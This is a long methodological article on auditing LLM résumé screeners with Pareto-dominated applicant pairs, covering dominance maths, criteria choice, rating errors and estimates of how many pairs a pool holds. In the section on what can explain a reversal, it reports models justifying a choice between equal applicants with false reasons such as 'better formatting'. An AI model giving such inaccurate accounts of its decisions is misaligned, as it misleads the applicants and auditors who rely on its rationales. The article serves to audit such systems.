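# The scarcity of dominated pairs in real applicant pools

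## What a dominated pair is and what it can show

Dominance is a way of comparing two options on several criteria without deciding how much each criterion counts. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. It has become useful to auditors of hiring software because many employers now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for the first reading of job applications.

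*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six forms of output from such a screening system, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a suitability score from 0 to 100 and a direct comparison of two résumés. The model can also write a rationale, which gives reasons for its decision, such as a strong technical background but thin experience. An auditor wants to know whether those reasons drove the decision, but can't tell this from reading the rationales, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any outcome.

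There is usually no answer key either. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier work scored models against human ratings or past hires, and that human recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Dominated pairs supply a partial answer key, because an applicant who is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one shouldn't rank below the other, even if nobody knows the right ranking of the whole pool.

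### Three applicants

Suppose three applicants for one job are rated from 1 to 5 on technical skill, experience and writing. Each of these is a criterion, meaning a quality that applicants are rated on and that people agree is better to have more of.

| Applicant | Technical skill | Experience | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A dominates B because A has higher ratings on skill and writing and the two tie on experience. A does not *strictly* dominate B, which would require a higher rating on every criterion. A and C are incomparable because C has the higher rating on skill, while A has higher ratings on experience and writing. B and C tie on writing but are also incomparable, because C has the higher rating on skill and B on experience. Two applicants with identical ratings on every criterion tie, and neither dominates. One of the pool's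 three pairs is dominated, so its comparable share is one third.

A reversal is a decision or score that favours the dominated applicant, as when B gets a higher score than A, or B makes the shortlist and A does not. Treating the two alike is a milder failure. Castleman and colleagues count the two failures separately, as choosing the less qualified candidate and as declining to choose. Across the nine models they tested, a median of 7% of errors were wrong choices, and the rest were abstentions.

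A model often treats both résumés in a pair equally when its output is coarse, such as a decision to shortlist. In one test by Roy and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a backend software job an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. An auditor who can get scores should therefore ask for them, since they can show differences that shortlisting decisions miss.

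### Why odd choices between incomparable applicants prove little

A model's rankings can be inconsistent with any fixed set of weights. Suppose the model ranks A above C, where C has one point more on skill and one point less on each of the other two criteria. Apparently a point of skill is worth less than a point of experience plus a point of writing. Suppose the model also ranks E, with ratings (2, 4, 4), above D, with ratings (1, 5, 5). E also has one point more on skill and one point less on each of the others. Under any weighted sum, C's lead over A and E's lead over D both equal $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, which would have to be negative for the first ranking and positive for the second.

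Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them produces both of these seemingly contradictory rankings. A scores 60 and C scores 40, while D scores 25 and E scores 32. The rule can be read sensibly, since D can barely do the technical work and moving from 1 to 2 on that rating matters more than moving from 4 to 5. This is holistic weighing, which means judging an applicant as a whole, with no fixed weights and with criteria allowed to interact.

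When criteria interact, the applicant ranked first can even be one whom no set of weights would put there. Ciaccia and Martinenghi state a theorem to this effect in *Reconciling Skyline and Ranking Queries*, a paper on database search. Suppose three applicants are rated (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2) on two criteria. With weights that add up to 1, the third applicant always scores 2, while the other two applicants' scores add up to 6. At least one of those two scores 3 or more, so the third applicant never comes first. But an employer who wants no weak spots, and so ranks applicants by their lowest rating, would choose the third.

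A defender of the model can argue this way for any applicant whom nobody dominates. Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti prove in *Skyline Queries, Front and Back* that every undominated option comes first under some scoring rule that never penalises a higher rating. Their rule for putting C first divides each applicant's three ratings by C's and takes the smallest of the three ratios as the score. C scores 1. Since nobody dominates C, any applicant with different ratings is below C on some criterion and so scores less than 1. Here A scores 4/5 and B scores 3/5. The rule may be contrived, but an auditor cannot exclude it if the only evidence is that the choice of C looks odd.

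### Why a reversal is different

This freedom can't change the order of A and B. We can turn B's ratings into A's one criterion at a time, from (3, 3, 4) to (4, 3, 4) to (4, 3, 5). If the score rises with each criterion, each step raises it, so A scores above B. This holds whether the rule adds the ratings, multiplies them or combines them in some other way, even if nobody can state the rule explicitly. The criteria may also interact, so that the size of each rise depends on the other ratings.

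The converse holds as well. If A does not dominate C and their ratings differ, then C is better on some criterion, and a rule that puts enough weight on that criterion ranks C first. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, C gets 21 and A gets 20. Putting the two halves together, for applicants $x$ and $y$:

$$x \text{ dominates } y \iff f(x) > f(y) \text{ for every } f \text{ that rises with each criterion.}$$

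Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Skyline Operator*, call the equivalence well known and give it in a slightly weaker form, for rules whose score never falls as a criterion improves. Such a rule can ignore a criterion. A rule that counts only experience, for example, gives A and B the same score of 3, so ties are possible, but B still can't score higher than A.

Ciaccia and Martinenghi also show that weighted sums alone, with the weights left free, single out the same undominated options as the whole family of rules that never penalise a higher value. An auditor can therefore accept the defence of holistic weighing without losing any dominated pairs, since assuming that the model uses some fixed but unknown weights would not add any.

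Choices between incomparable applicants do become evidence when together they imply a reversal. Suppose A dominates B, C is incomparable with both, and the model picks C over A and B over C in head-to-head comparisons. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they place B above A, which no rule whose score rises with each criterion allows. This two-step reversal still depends on A and B, the only dominated pair in the pool.

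The same principle appears under other names. Researchers in monotonic classification, the branch of machine learning that builds this constraint into its models, call a breach of it a monotonicity violation. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student whose 22 marks are all equal to or worse than a classmate's but who gets the higher final grade. Castleman and colleagues apply the principle to yes-or-no criteria, taking it as an axiom of valid screening that a candidate with all of a rival's relevant qualifications, plus more, must rank higher.

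### What can still explain a reversal

A reversal shows that the model did not decide from these ratings by consistently applying a rule that rewards merit on each listed criterion. The reversal alone does not show why. The explanation could be an unlisted factor, a rating error, random variation between runs, an unfaithful rationale, or a combination of these.

Unlisted factors range from the legitimate, such as a work permit that the auditor forgot to include, to the absurd. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how single sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its final answer, found that the verdict on an applicant for an IT job got worse when the reasoning mentioned unrelated facts, such as that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish. An applicant could therefore dominate a rival on every listed criterion and still lose because the reasoning mentioned languages.

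Presentation order is another such factor. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then the more likely choice, but that may not follow, because the models could also declare a tie. Either way, an auditor should run every head-to-head comparison in both orders before calling a result a reversal.

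Rating errors can come from the auditor, if A's writing was never really better than B's, or from the model, if it misreads an application. Roy and colleagues deleted three required qualifications and asked each model to mark which were present. The models caught between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the deletions. A model that misses most deletions could rank B above A even if it weighs the criteria perfectly.

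The same model can also, by chance, score the same application differently on two occasions, and the size of the difference seems to depend heavily on the system. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of demographic bias in résumé screening, reports minimal variance across repeated runs at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness in a model's choice of words. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of commercial chatbots as résumé screeners, reports standard deviations from zero to 9.8 points for scores that mostly lie between 40 and 95.

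How much a single reversal shows depends heavily on how noisy the scores are. Suppose a model scores A five points above B on average, with independent, normally distributed noise on each score. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, B scores higher in about 1% of single runs. If it is 9.8 points, B scores higher in about 36%. One reversal from the noisier system is nearly worthless as evidence about its criteria, though the noise is itself a serious defect in a hiring tool. The remedy is to score each résumé repeatedly, and Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per résumé even at temperature 0.

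That leaves the rationale, which was the auditor's original concern. Castleman and colleagues examined model outputs on pairs of equally qualified applicants. In some, the model acknowledged that the applicants were equal, then justified choosing one with a false claim, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. An unfaithful rationale often goes together with an unlisted factor. The rationale is misleading if it omits a factor that affected the decision, but if the model cites that factor, the rationale may be faithful and the auditor's list of criteria too short.

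Testing rationales directly is hard. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried it with quiz questions, so the "candidates" were answer options with short profiles, not job applicants. A model would reject an option because its profile lacked, say, a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again, using an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control. In the clearest result, on about 380 items and three small open models, only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option in 25 items, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. So the stated reason seems to bear on the model's choice some of the time. A second set of three models did not reproduce the effect, and Rastogi leaves open whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

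Dominated pairs avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose the ratings prove correct when checked, and the model keeps choosing B over A across many runs and in both orders. Then a rationale that mentions only skill, experience and writing, and treats more of each as better, can't fully explain the decision. The auditor can conclude this without any theory of how the model works internally.

A model that ranks A above B may be using all three criteria, writing alone, or résumé length, if better applicants happen to write longer résumés. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat good performance on dominated pairs as necessary but not sufficient for valid screening.

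### The shortage of pairs

All of this requires dominated pairs, and real pools with many criteria hold few useful ones. Each added criterion gives the weaker applicant another chance to be ahead on something. If the applicants above were also rated on teamwork, and B got a 4 and A a 3, the pool would lose its only dominated pair. The pairs that remain dominated under many criteria tend to match a strong applicant with a weak one, and almost any rule gets those right, including one that ignores half the criteria. Close pairs are a harder test. In the experiments by Castleman and colleagues, GPT-4o-Mini picked the better résumé in 86 to 97% of pairs that differed by three qualifications, depending on which model had written the résumés, but in only 50 to 59% of pairs that differed by one. Close pairs are also the first to disappear as criteria are added, because they become incomparable if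 the stronger applicant is even slightly behind on one new criterion.

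## Choosing the criteria and rating the applicants on them

Every added criterion removes dominated pairs, so an auditor can easily find more of them by keeping the list of criteria short. But a reversal is less convincing if the list omits something the employer has good reason to care about, because the applicant who looks dominated may be the better one.

### Where the list comes from

An auditor can take the criteria from the job advertisement, the employer's scoring rubric, or the reasons in the model's rationales, and the choice changes what a reversal means.

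Castleman and colleagues used language models to sort the text of 186 job advertisements into required and preferred qualifications, and treated everything else as irrelevant. A reversal on such a list means that the model favoured an applicant who was weaker on what the employer publicly asked for. The employer can't easily disown the list, because it wrote the list before seeing any applicants.

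It can be hard to rate applicants on the qualifications in a job advertisement, though. One qualification in the study was "technical curiosity and passion for staying current with industry trends", which only one résumé in a pair claimed, in its summary. Six of nine models declined to choose between the two. Castleman and colleagues count that as an error, but a recruiter who doubted the claim might also have ignored it.

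In another pair, the criterion was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One applicant had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models rated the applicants equal, which again counted as an error. But if the applicant without a degree had enough practical experience, both met the criterion as written and that rating was correct. An auditor should rewrite such a criterion as something raters can score, such as technical training from any source, before looking for pairs.

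The employer's rubric is usually closer to a list of criteria already. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models rate CVs on required skills, experience, seniority, domain, preferred skills, education and evidence. If the employer puts a rubric like this in the prompt, a reversal means that the model failed to follow its instructions. However, auditors need to check when each criterion applies. This rubric counts preferred skills and education only when certain eligibility conditions hold. If one condition were meeting the minimum requirements, for example, a better degree wouldn't help an applicant who missed them, and a model could correctly give the same score to two such applicants who differed only in their degrees.

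Rubrics can also omit criteria that matter. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a matching system whose developers learned from recruiters that education level and language requirements mattered, but left both out because they had too little labelled data. An auditor who used that system's list to test a language model that reads whole résumés could label an applicant "dominated" who was the only one of the pair to speak the required language. The auditor would then be unable to show that the model was wrong to prefer that applicant.

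Criteria taken from the model's rationales test those rationales most directly, because a reversal on them means that the stated reasons can't fully explain the verdict, whatever the employer wanted. But the test is circular if the auditor rates each pair only on the reasons given for that pair, since a model can cite leadership for one applicant and certificates for the next, depending on which supports the verdict. It is better to collect reasons from one batch of applicants, fix a single list, and look for reversals in another batch.

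The auditor can fix a list of criteria in advance from the advertisement and the rubric, and use the rationales to help find what is missing from it. If leadership comes up repeatedly in the rationales but appears in neither document, either it belongs on the list or the model is using a criterion that nobody asked for, which is itself a finding.

### What an omitted criterion does

Suppose A dominates B on every listed criterion, but the auditor has left one out. If the missing criterion is independent of the others and continuous, so that exact ties don't occur, B leads on it half the time. Half of the pairs that appear dominated therefore aren't. With two such omissions, the share rises to three quarters, and with $m$ it is $1 - 2^{-m}$.

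A model that uses the missing criterion will favour B mainly when B leads on it. Most reversals will therefore come from the half of pairs in which A no longer dominates B once that criterion is counted, so the omission excuses more than half of them.

Adding the missing criterion to the list takes away this excuse, but it removes the same half of the pairs. If the employer really uses the criterion, this loss matters less than it seems, because those pairs were never sound evidence. Adding a criterion the employer doesn't use is a serious mistake, because it discards half of the sound pairs without answering a real objection. A longer list is therefore not always more cautious. A reasonable test for each proposed criterion is whether the employer would be willing to tell a rejected applicant that it counted.

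Independence is also close to the worst case. Applicants who are strong on one criterion are often strong on others, and then omitting a criterion does much less damage. Suppose A's lead over B on criterion $i$ is $G + S_i$, where $G$ is a general difference between the two applicants and $S_i$ is specific to the criterion. Let $G$ and all the $S_i$ be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Then A's leads on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5.

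A leads on all $k$ criteria exactly when $-G$ is the smallest of these $k+1$ draws, which has probability $1/(k+1)$. With one more criterion, the probability is $1/(k+2)$. The share of apparent dominated pairs that survive the extra criterion is therefore

$$\frac{1/(k+2)}{1/(k+1)} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}.$$

With ten listed criteria, adding one that was left out ends the dominance in only 1 dominated pair in 12. The omissions to worry about are therefore criteria that have little to do with general ability, such as a licence, a language or a willingness to work nights.

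Auditors can also save effort by not rating everyone on the long list. They can find pairs on a short list, then rate the extra criteria only for the reversals and for a sample of the other pairs. If A still dominates B on the long list, the reversal has survived the objection. (Merging related criteria also shortens the list, at a price that a later section covers.)

### When more is not better

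Dominance depends on the assumption that more of each criterion is better, which Castleman and colleagues make for every relevant qualification. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats ten years of relevant experience as better than five for a job that requires five.

Some employers would disagree. The rubric in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) includes whether an applicant's seniority matches the posting. The prompt in *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) instructs a model comparing two profiles to check whether a candidate is overqualified. A model that applies either criterion might pass over the ten-year applicant, which would not be a reversal in any useful sense.

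*Too Good to Hire?*, by Roman Galperin, Oliver Hahl and colleagues, reports four experiments in which hiring managers penalised highly capable candidates compared with less capable but adequate ones. The managers assumed that these candidates cared less about the organisation's mission and would make less effort for it. They also expected the highly capable candidates to have more outside offers and so be more likely to leave.

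The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Thought Branches*, a small model, Qwen3-8B, screened applicants for the mid-level IT job. On one résumé, the chance of an interview fell by 2.7 percentage points after "So maybe he's too senior" appeared in the model's reasoning. On another, it fell by 3.4 points after the model wrote that the applicant was a managing member and chief technology officer. The paper concludes that remarks about overqualification were among the most common sentences that strongly encouraged a "no". But in its tables, "So maybe he's overqualified" *raised* the chance by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four of the eight résumés. This suggests to me that seniority can count against an applicant, but I'm not very confident about when.

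The penalty may also depend on the applicant's gender. Noelle Wiker, describing the experiments by Galperin and colleagues for Carnegie Mellon University, writes that being overqualified can help women. Quartz's *Being overqualified for a job impacts women and men differently* reports that hiring managers were more likely to hire overqualified women than overqualified men, because they expected the men to leave soon and thought the women were keen on the job. Campbell and Hahl (2022), in *He's Overqualified, She's Highly Committed*, examined such assumptions about commitment in a study with 508 participants. An auditor who excuses every reversal against an overqualified applicant could therefore also excuse discrimination, so the excused reversals should be counted separately and split by gender.

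How to handle a doubtful criterion depends on where a higher value stops being better. If extra experience stops helping at some point but never hurts, the auditor can cap the rating, so that an applicant with $x$ years gets $\min(x, c)$ for some cap $c$. For example, one advertisement that Castleman and colleagues reproduce requires at least three years in data science, and nothing in it indicates that eight years are better than four. If the employer confirms that three years are enough, the auditor can set $c = 3$.

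If too much experience can count against an applicant, a cap isn't enough. Suppose the cap is seven years, A has twenty, B has seven, and A writes slightly better. With the cap, the two tie on experience and A dominates, but the model may still rank B higher because A looks overqualified. To avoid this, the auditor should keep only pairs in which both applicants are at or below the cap.

Some criteria have no agreed direction and should come off the list. Frequent job changes can suggest restlessness or breadth, and a high previous salary can suggest merit or an expensive hire. These factors can still explain a reversal, so the auditor should check whether the two applicants differ much on them and set the reversal aside if they do. The exception is a factor that the law bars the employer from considering, such as past pay in some places. A difference in that factor is not a reason to set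 the reversal aside.

Auditors should settle these directions before they see the model's decisions, or they will be tempted to explain away real failures. Roy and colleagues estimated that removing automated testing, a required skill, from a backend engineer's résumé raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 2 points. They also estimated that adding experience with a hospital information system to a hospital manager's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's score by 1.8. These are point estimates and may be noise, but even if the effects are real, they don't justify deciding that less testing experience is better.

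### How rating errors create false pairs

Someone still has to turn free text into ratings. Dominance is unusually sensitive to mistakes here because the order of the two applicants must be right on every criterion at once. Suppose there are ten independent criteria, and the ratings put two applicants in the wrong order 5% of the time on each, with errors also independent. The share of apparent dominated pairs that are real is

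$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With a 10% error rate, it is $0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$, so about two thirds of the apparent pairs are false. (Coarse scales add ties to the problem, which need separate treatment.)

Correlation between the criteria raises the share of apparently dominated pairs that are really dominated. In the model with a general difference $G$, A is equally likely to lead on any number of the ten criteria from none to all. For an error rate $e$ and $r = e/(1-e)$, this share is $1/(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{10})$, which is about 95% when $e$ is 5% and 89% when it is 10%. Real pools probably fall between these figures and the ones for independent criteria.

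Correlated *errors*, however, can make one applicant falsely appear to dominate another. For example, a rater who forms a good first impression of A may rate A too highly on every criterion. Having each rater score all the applicants on one criterion before moving to the next should reduce this. If a model does the rating, using a separate call for each criterion should also help.

It's hard to say what error rate to expect. Roy and colleagues asked 15 domain experts to compare résumés with copies in which one qualification was missing or added, and about 80% of the 186 judgements matched the intended order. The other 20% isn't an error rate per criterion, because the experts judged whole résumés and a verdict of "equivalent" counted as a mismatch. The researchers also made the task easier than rating real applications by highlighting the edits. Castleman and colleagues specified what each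 of their generated pairs should contain, but when they checked 80 by hand, they still removed four for minor errors. I suspect that an error rate of 5% per criterion is optimistic for real applications and vague criteria.

Language models are cheaper raters, but their errors can be biased in one direction. The models that Roy and colleagues tested reliably detected added preferred qualifications but were worse at detecting deletions. Suppose B knows SQL, A doesn't, and A leads on everything else. If a model wrongly credits A with SQL, B loses its only advantage in the ratings, and A appears to dominate B although the pair is incomparable. One precaution is to have the model quote the passage that supports each rating and have a person check the quotation.

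Repeating the ratings reveals only errors that vary between runs. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same rubric seven times on 572 unchanged CVs. The verdict of "fit" or "not fit" differed from a CV's most common verdict in 5.6% of cases for GPT-6 Luna and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A third model, Laya, gave identical results every time. Averaging over runs would reduce the variation in the first two models' ratings, but a model that misreads a CV the same way in every run will still look reliable.

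The auditor must also decide whether the audited model should supply the ratings. If the model overlooks A's SQL both when rating and when deciding, its ratings may show the pair as incomparable, and the auditor will miss the failure. Independent raters would catch it. The model's ratings are still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether its decisions agree with its own reading of the applications. A reversal on those ratings is hard to blame on the auditor's judgement.

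An auditor can estimate the error rate by having a second rater independently rate a sample of the applicants. If each rater puts a pair of applicants in the wrong order with probability $e$, and their errors are independent, they disagree about the order with probability $2e(1-e)$. If they disagree on 9.5% of pairs, the estimated error rate is therefore 5%, and if they disagree on 18%, it is 10%. The developers of the matching system described earlier couldn't do this calculation, because each value in their records came from a single recruiter.

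### Rating the reversals again

False pairs are especially common among reversals. If B, the applicant rated weaker, is really ahead on some criterion, a sensible model will sometimes rank B higher, and the rating error makes this look like a failure. Suppose there are 1,000 apparent dominated pairs, with ten independent criteria and a 5% error rate on each. About 599 of the pairs are real and 401 are false. If the model ranks B higher in 2% of the real pairs and 10% of the false ones, the auditor will find about 52 reversals, only about 12 of them in real pairs.

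An auditor should therefore have every reversal rated again before reporting it. The new rater must not see the model's decision, its rationale or the first ratings. Mixing in pairs that produced no reversal also helps, because a rater who knows that every pair is a suspected failure may look for hidden strengths in the dominated applicant.

The non-reversals also affect the reversal rate. In the example, the raw rate is 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%. If the auditor removes false pairs only from the reversals, the rate drops to 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, which is too low because hundreds of false pairs remain in the denominator. The true rate is 12 in 599, or 2%. The auditor can estimate that denominator by rating a random sample of the 948 non-reversals again. About 62% of the sample should prove real.

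The second rating can be wrong too. With the same 5% error rate, it would confirm all ten orders for about 7 of the 12 real reversals and 1 of the 40 false ones. A confirmed reversal is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a failed confirmation doesn't show that the model ranked the pair correctly. Where the two ratings disagree, a third rater should rate the applicants on the disputed criterion, again without knowing which applicant the model chose.

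## Estimating how many dominated pairs a pool holds

Rating 1,000 applicants on ten criteria takes 10,000 ratings, not counting the work of rating the reversals again. Before starting, an auditor should estimate how many dominated pairs the ratings will reveal. Under simple assumptions, this takes one line of arithmetic. But those assumptions don't hold in real pools, where the true number can be almost a hundred times larger than the estimate or close to zero.

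### Independent criteria without ties

Suppose the criteria are independent and no two applicants tie on any of them. (Ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which the next section deals with.) Take two applicants at random. The first leads on any one criterion with probability 1/2, and so leads on all $d$ criteria with probability $2^{-d}$. The same goes for the second. The comparable share is therefore $2 \times 2^{-d} = 2^{1-d}$, as Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive for optimisation problems with many goals. A pool of $n$ applicants contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of dominated pairs is

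$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times 2^{1-d} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2^d}.$$

| Applicants | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 15 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,244 | 39 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 31,219 | 976 | 30.5 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3,124,688 | 97,646 | 3,051 | 95 |

The formula does not depend on how the ratings are spread. Fill and Sun (2024), in *On the probability of a Pareto record*, note that dominance stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the ratings. A criterion on which most applicants score near the top therefore removes as many dominated pairs as one with evenly spread scores, as long as nobody ties.

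Each extra criterion halves the expected number of dominated pairs. The total number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the pool size, so a pool about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as large makes up for one more criterion. Ten more criteria require a pool 32 times as large. An auditor who wants at least $M$ dominated pairs can use at most $\log_2(n(n-1)/M)$ criteria. For 100 pairs, the limit is 13 criteria with 1,000 applicants and 8 with 200.

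The table gives averages, and a particular pool can fall well short of them. Dominated pairs cluster because an applicant who is strong on everything dominates many others. One applicant leads two given rivals on all $d$ criteria with probability $3^{-d}$, well above the $4^{-d}$ that would apply if the two comparisons were independent. For 1,000 applicants on ten criteria, this clustering raises the standard deviation of the count from 31 to about 176. On 15 criteria, the standard deviation is about 13 and the average is only 30.5.

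### How many criteria are too many

With enough criteria, most applicants have nobody who dominates them, but it takes many more criteria before the pool has no dominated pairs left. For 1,000 applicants, it takes about 7 criteria for most to be undominated and about 20 for dominated pairs to disappear.

| Criteria | Expected dominated pairs among 1,000 applicants | Applicants whom nobody dominates |
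|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31,219 | 16% |
| 7 | 7,805 | 40% |
| 8 | 3,902 | 54% |
| 10 | 976 | 77% |
| 15 | 30.5 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 99.9% |

With eight criteria, most applicants already have no rival who dominates them, but the pool still contains almost 4,000 dominated pairs. An auditor who checked only whether a typical applicant was dominated would stop looking for pairs far too early.

The gap arises because the typical applicant differs from the average one. On each criterion, some fraction of the pool is ahead of a given applicant. The product of these $d$ fractions is the chance that a random rival dominates that applicant. Each fraction is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its natural logarithm averages $-1$. For a typical applicant the product is therefore around $e^{-d}$, so about $n e^{-d}$ rivals dominate them. That number falls to 1 when $d = \ln n$, which is 6.9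 for 1,000 applicants.

The *average* of the product is $2^{-d}$, which is much larger, because a few applicants are weak on nearly everything and have many dominating rivals. The expected number of dominated pairs is about $n^2 2^{-d}$, which falls to 1 only when $d = 2\log_2 n$, or 19.9 for 1,000 applicants. With ten criteria, the expected number is 976, but only about 235 applicants are dominated, each by about four rivals on average.

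Jacobovic and Zuk (2023), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, prove that $\ln n$ is the dividing line for a single applicant. If the number of criteria grows faster than that, the chance that nobody dominates the applicant approaches 1, and if it grows more slowly, the chance approaches 0. (Coarse ratings move the line.) They also give an exact recursion for this chance, $p_{d,n}$:

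$$p_{d,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} p_{d-1,u}, \qquad p_{1,n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

This works because, once the pool is sorted by one criterion, the applicant in place $u$ can be dominated only by the $u-1$ applicants above. To be undominated in the whole pool, that applicant therefore only has to avoid being dominated within the top $u$ on the other $d-1$ criteria.

The recursion is safer than the most common approximation in this literature. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel studied the number of undominated points in 1966. For a fixed number of criteria $d$ and a very large pool of $n$ applicants, that number is roughly $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$. For 1,000 applicants and ten criteria, this formula gives 99 undominated applicants, but the right number is about 765. With that many criteria, the approximation works only for far larger pools.

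*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) extends this line of work from the single applicant to the whole pool. Even if each applicant is almost certainly free of dominance, a growing pool can still contain more and more exceptions. Ilienko and Jin count the applicants who dominate at least one other, a count that by symmetry behaves like the number who are dominated. In a pool of $n$ applicants, the count grows without limit if the number of criteria falls further and further below $2\log_2 n$ as the pool grows, and goes to zero if the number of criteria rises further and further above it.

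At the threshold, with $d = 2\log_2 n + c$, the number of dominated pairs approaches a Poisson distribution with mean $2^{-c}$, which describes how many rare, unrelated events happen when there are many opportunities for them. For 1,000 applicants on 20 criteria, the mean is 0.95, so the chance of finding no dominated pair is about $e^{-0.95}$, or 39%. That chance rises to 79% with 22 criteria and 97% with 25, so a pool probably has no dominated pairs only once $d$ is a little above the threshold.

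The proof has to show that overlapping pairs become negligible. There are about $n^3$ ways for two pairs to share an applicant, and the most common kinds of overlap each have probability $3^{-d}$. At $d = 2\log_2 n$ the product is about $n^{-0.17}$, which goes to zero so slowly that the pool must be about 59 times as large to halve it. For 1,000 applicants on 20 criteria, the variance of the number of dominated pairs is 1.5, compared with 0.95 for a Poisson count with the same mean. The pairs still cluster somewhat, so the real chance of finding none is probably a little above the Poisson estimate of 39%.

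Ilienko and Jin also ask at how many criteria a pool stops containing applicants who dominate exactly two others, exactly three, and so on. Surprisingly, the threshold is the same for each number, at about $e \ln n - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\ln n$ criteria, or 17.8 for 1,000 applicants. This is roughly because beyond that point the pool no longer contains anyone strong enough to expect to dominate even one rival, and an applicant who is that strong could easily dominate two or three. The result is discouraging for an auditor, because the evidence would be easier to interpret if every pair had separate applicants, but by 18 criteria, where the overlaps have largely gone, a pool of 1,000 has only about four dominated pairs left.

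Simulations show much the same pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues generated 30 random optimisation problems for each number of goals from 2 to 20. Each problem had 1,024 possible solutions, close to the 1,000 applicants in the table. With two goals, less than 5% of the solutions were undominated. The proportion reached about 50% with seven goals and more than 99% with 20. The recursion gives about 40% for seven independent criteria, but the simulated solutions were not independent draws, so an exact match would be surprising.

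The match is closer in small random samples. Among ten random solutions, about 30% were undominated with two goals and 50% with three, compared with the recursion's 29% and 51%. Allmendinger and colleagues also tested the formula for pairs and found small but significant departures from it. They traced these to slight accidental correlations between the goals, so even weak correlations can noticeably change the forecast.

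### Correlated criteria

Independence is a poor assumption for applicants' ratings. Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, call it impractical even for their data, because the same item produces all the scores, so they are generally related. An applicant's ratings are generally related for the same reason.

Fill and Sun prove that the share of comparable pairs is at least $2^{1-d}$ if the criteria are positively associated, which roughly means that high values on some go with high values on others. The share is at most $2^{1-d}$ if the criteria are negatively associated, so that high values on some go with low values on others.

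In the previous section's model with a general difference between two applicants, any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5. A given applicant leads on all $d$ criteria with probability $1/(d+1)$, so the comparable share is $2/(d+1)$. With ten criteria and 1,000 applicants, this gives about 90,800 dominated pairs, compared with 976 under the formula for independent criteria.

| Correlation between every two criteria | Pairs among 1,000 applicants, 10 criteria | Pairs among 1,000 applicants, 20 criteria |
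|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 6,600 | 340 |
| 0.2 | 18,300 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 36,300 | 10,700 |
| 0.5 | 90,800 | 47,600 |

These figures assume normally distributed ratings. They come from a formula that Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, take from earlier work by Steck. For a correlation of $\rho$, it gives

$$\text{comparable share} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(Z\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{d}\right],$$

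where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. Here $Z$ represents the general difference between the two applicants. Once we fix it, the criteria are independent again, so the chance of leading on all of them is the chance of leading on one, raised to the power $d$. We then average over the possible values of $Z$. When $\rho = 0.5$ the square root equals 1 and $\Phi(Z)$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of its $d$-th power is then $1/(d+1)$, as before.

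Pinasco and colleagues also show that, for any positive correlation $\rho$, the share shrinks like $d^{\,1-1/\rho}$ as the number of criteria $d$ grows, apart from logarithmic factors. It therefore no longer halves with each added criterion, and the thresholds of 7 and 20 no longer apply. With a correlation of 0.5, doubling a long list of criteria roughly halves the share. In the table, even a correlation of 0.1 leaves a few hundred pairs on 20 criteria, compared with about one under independence.

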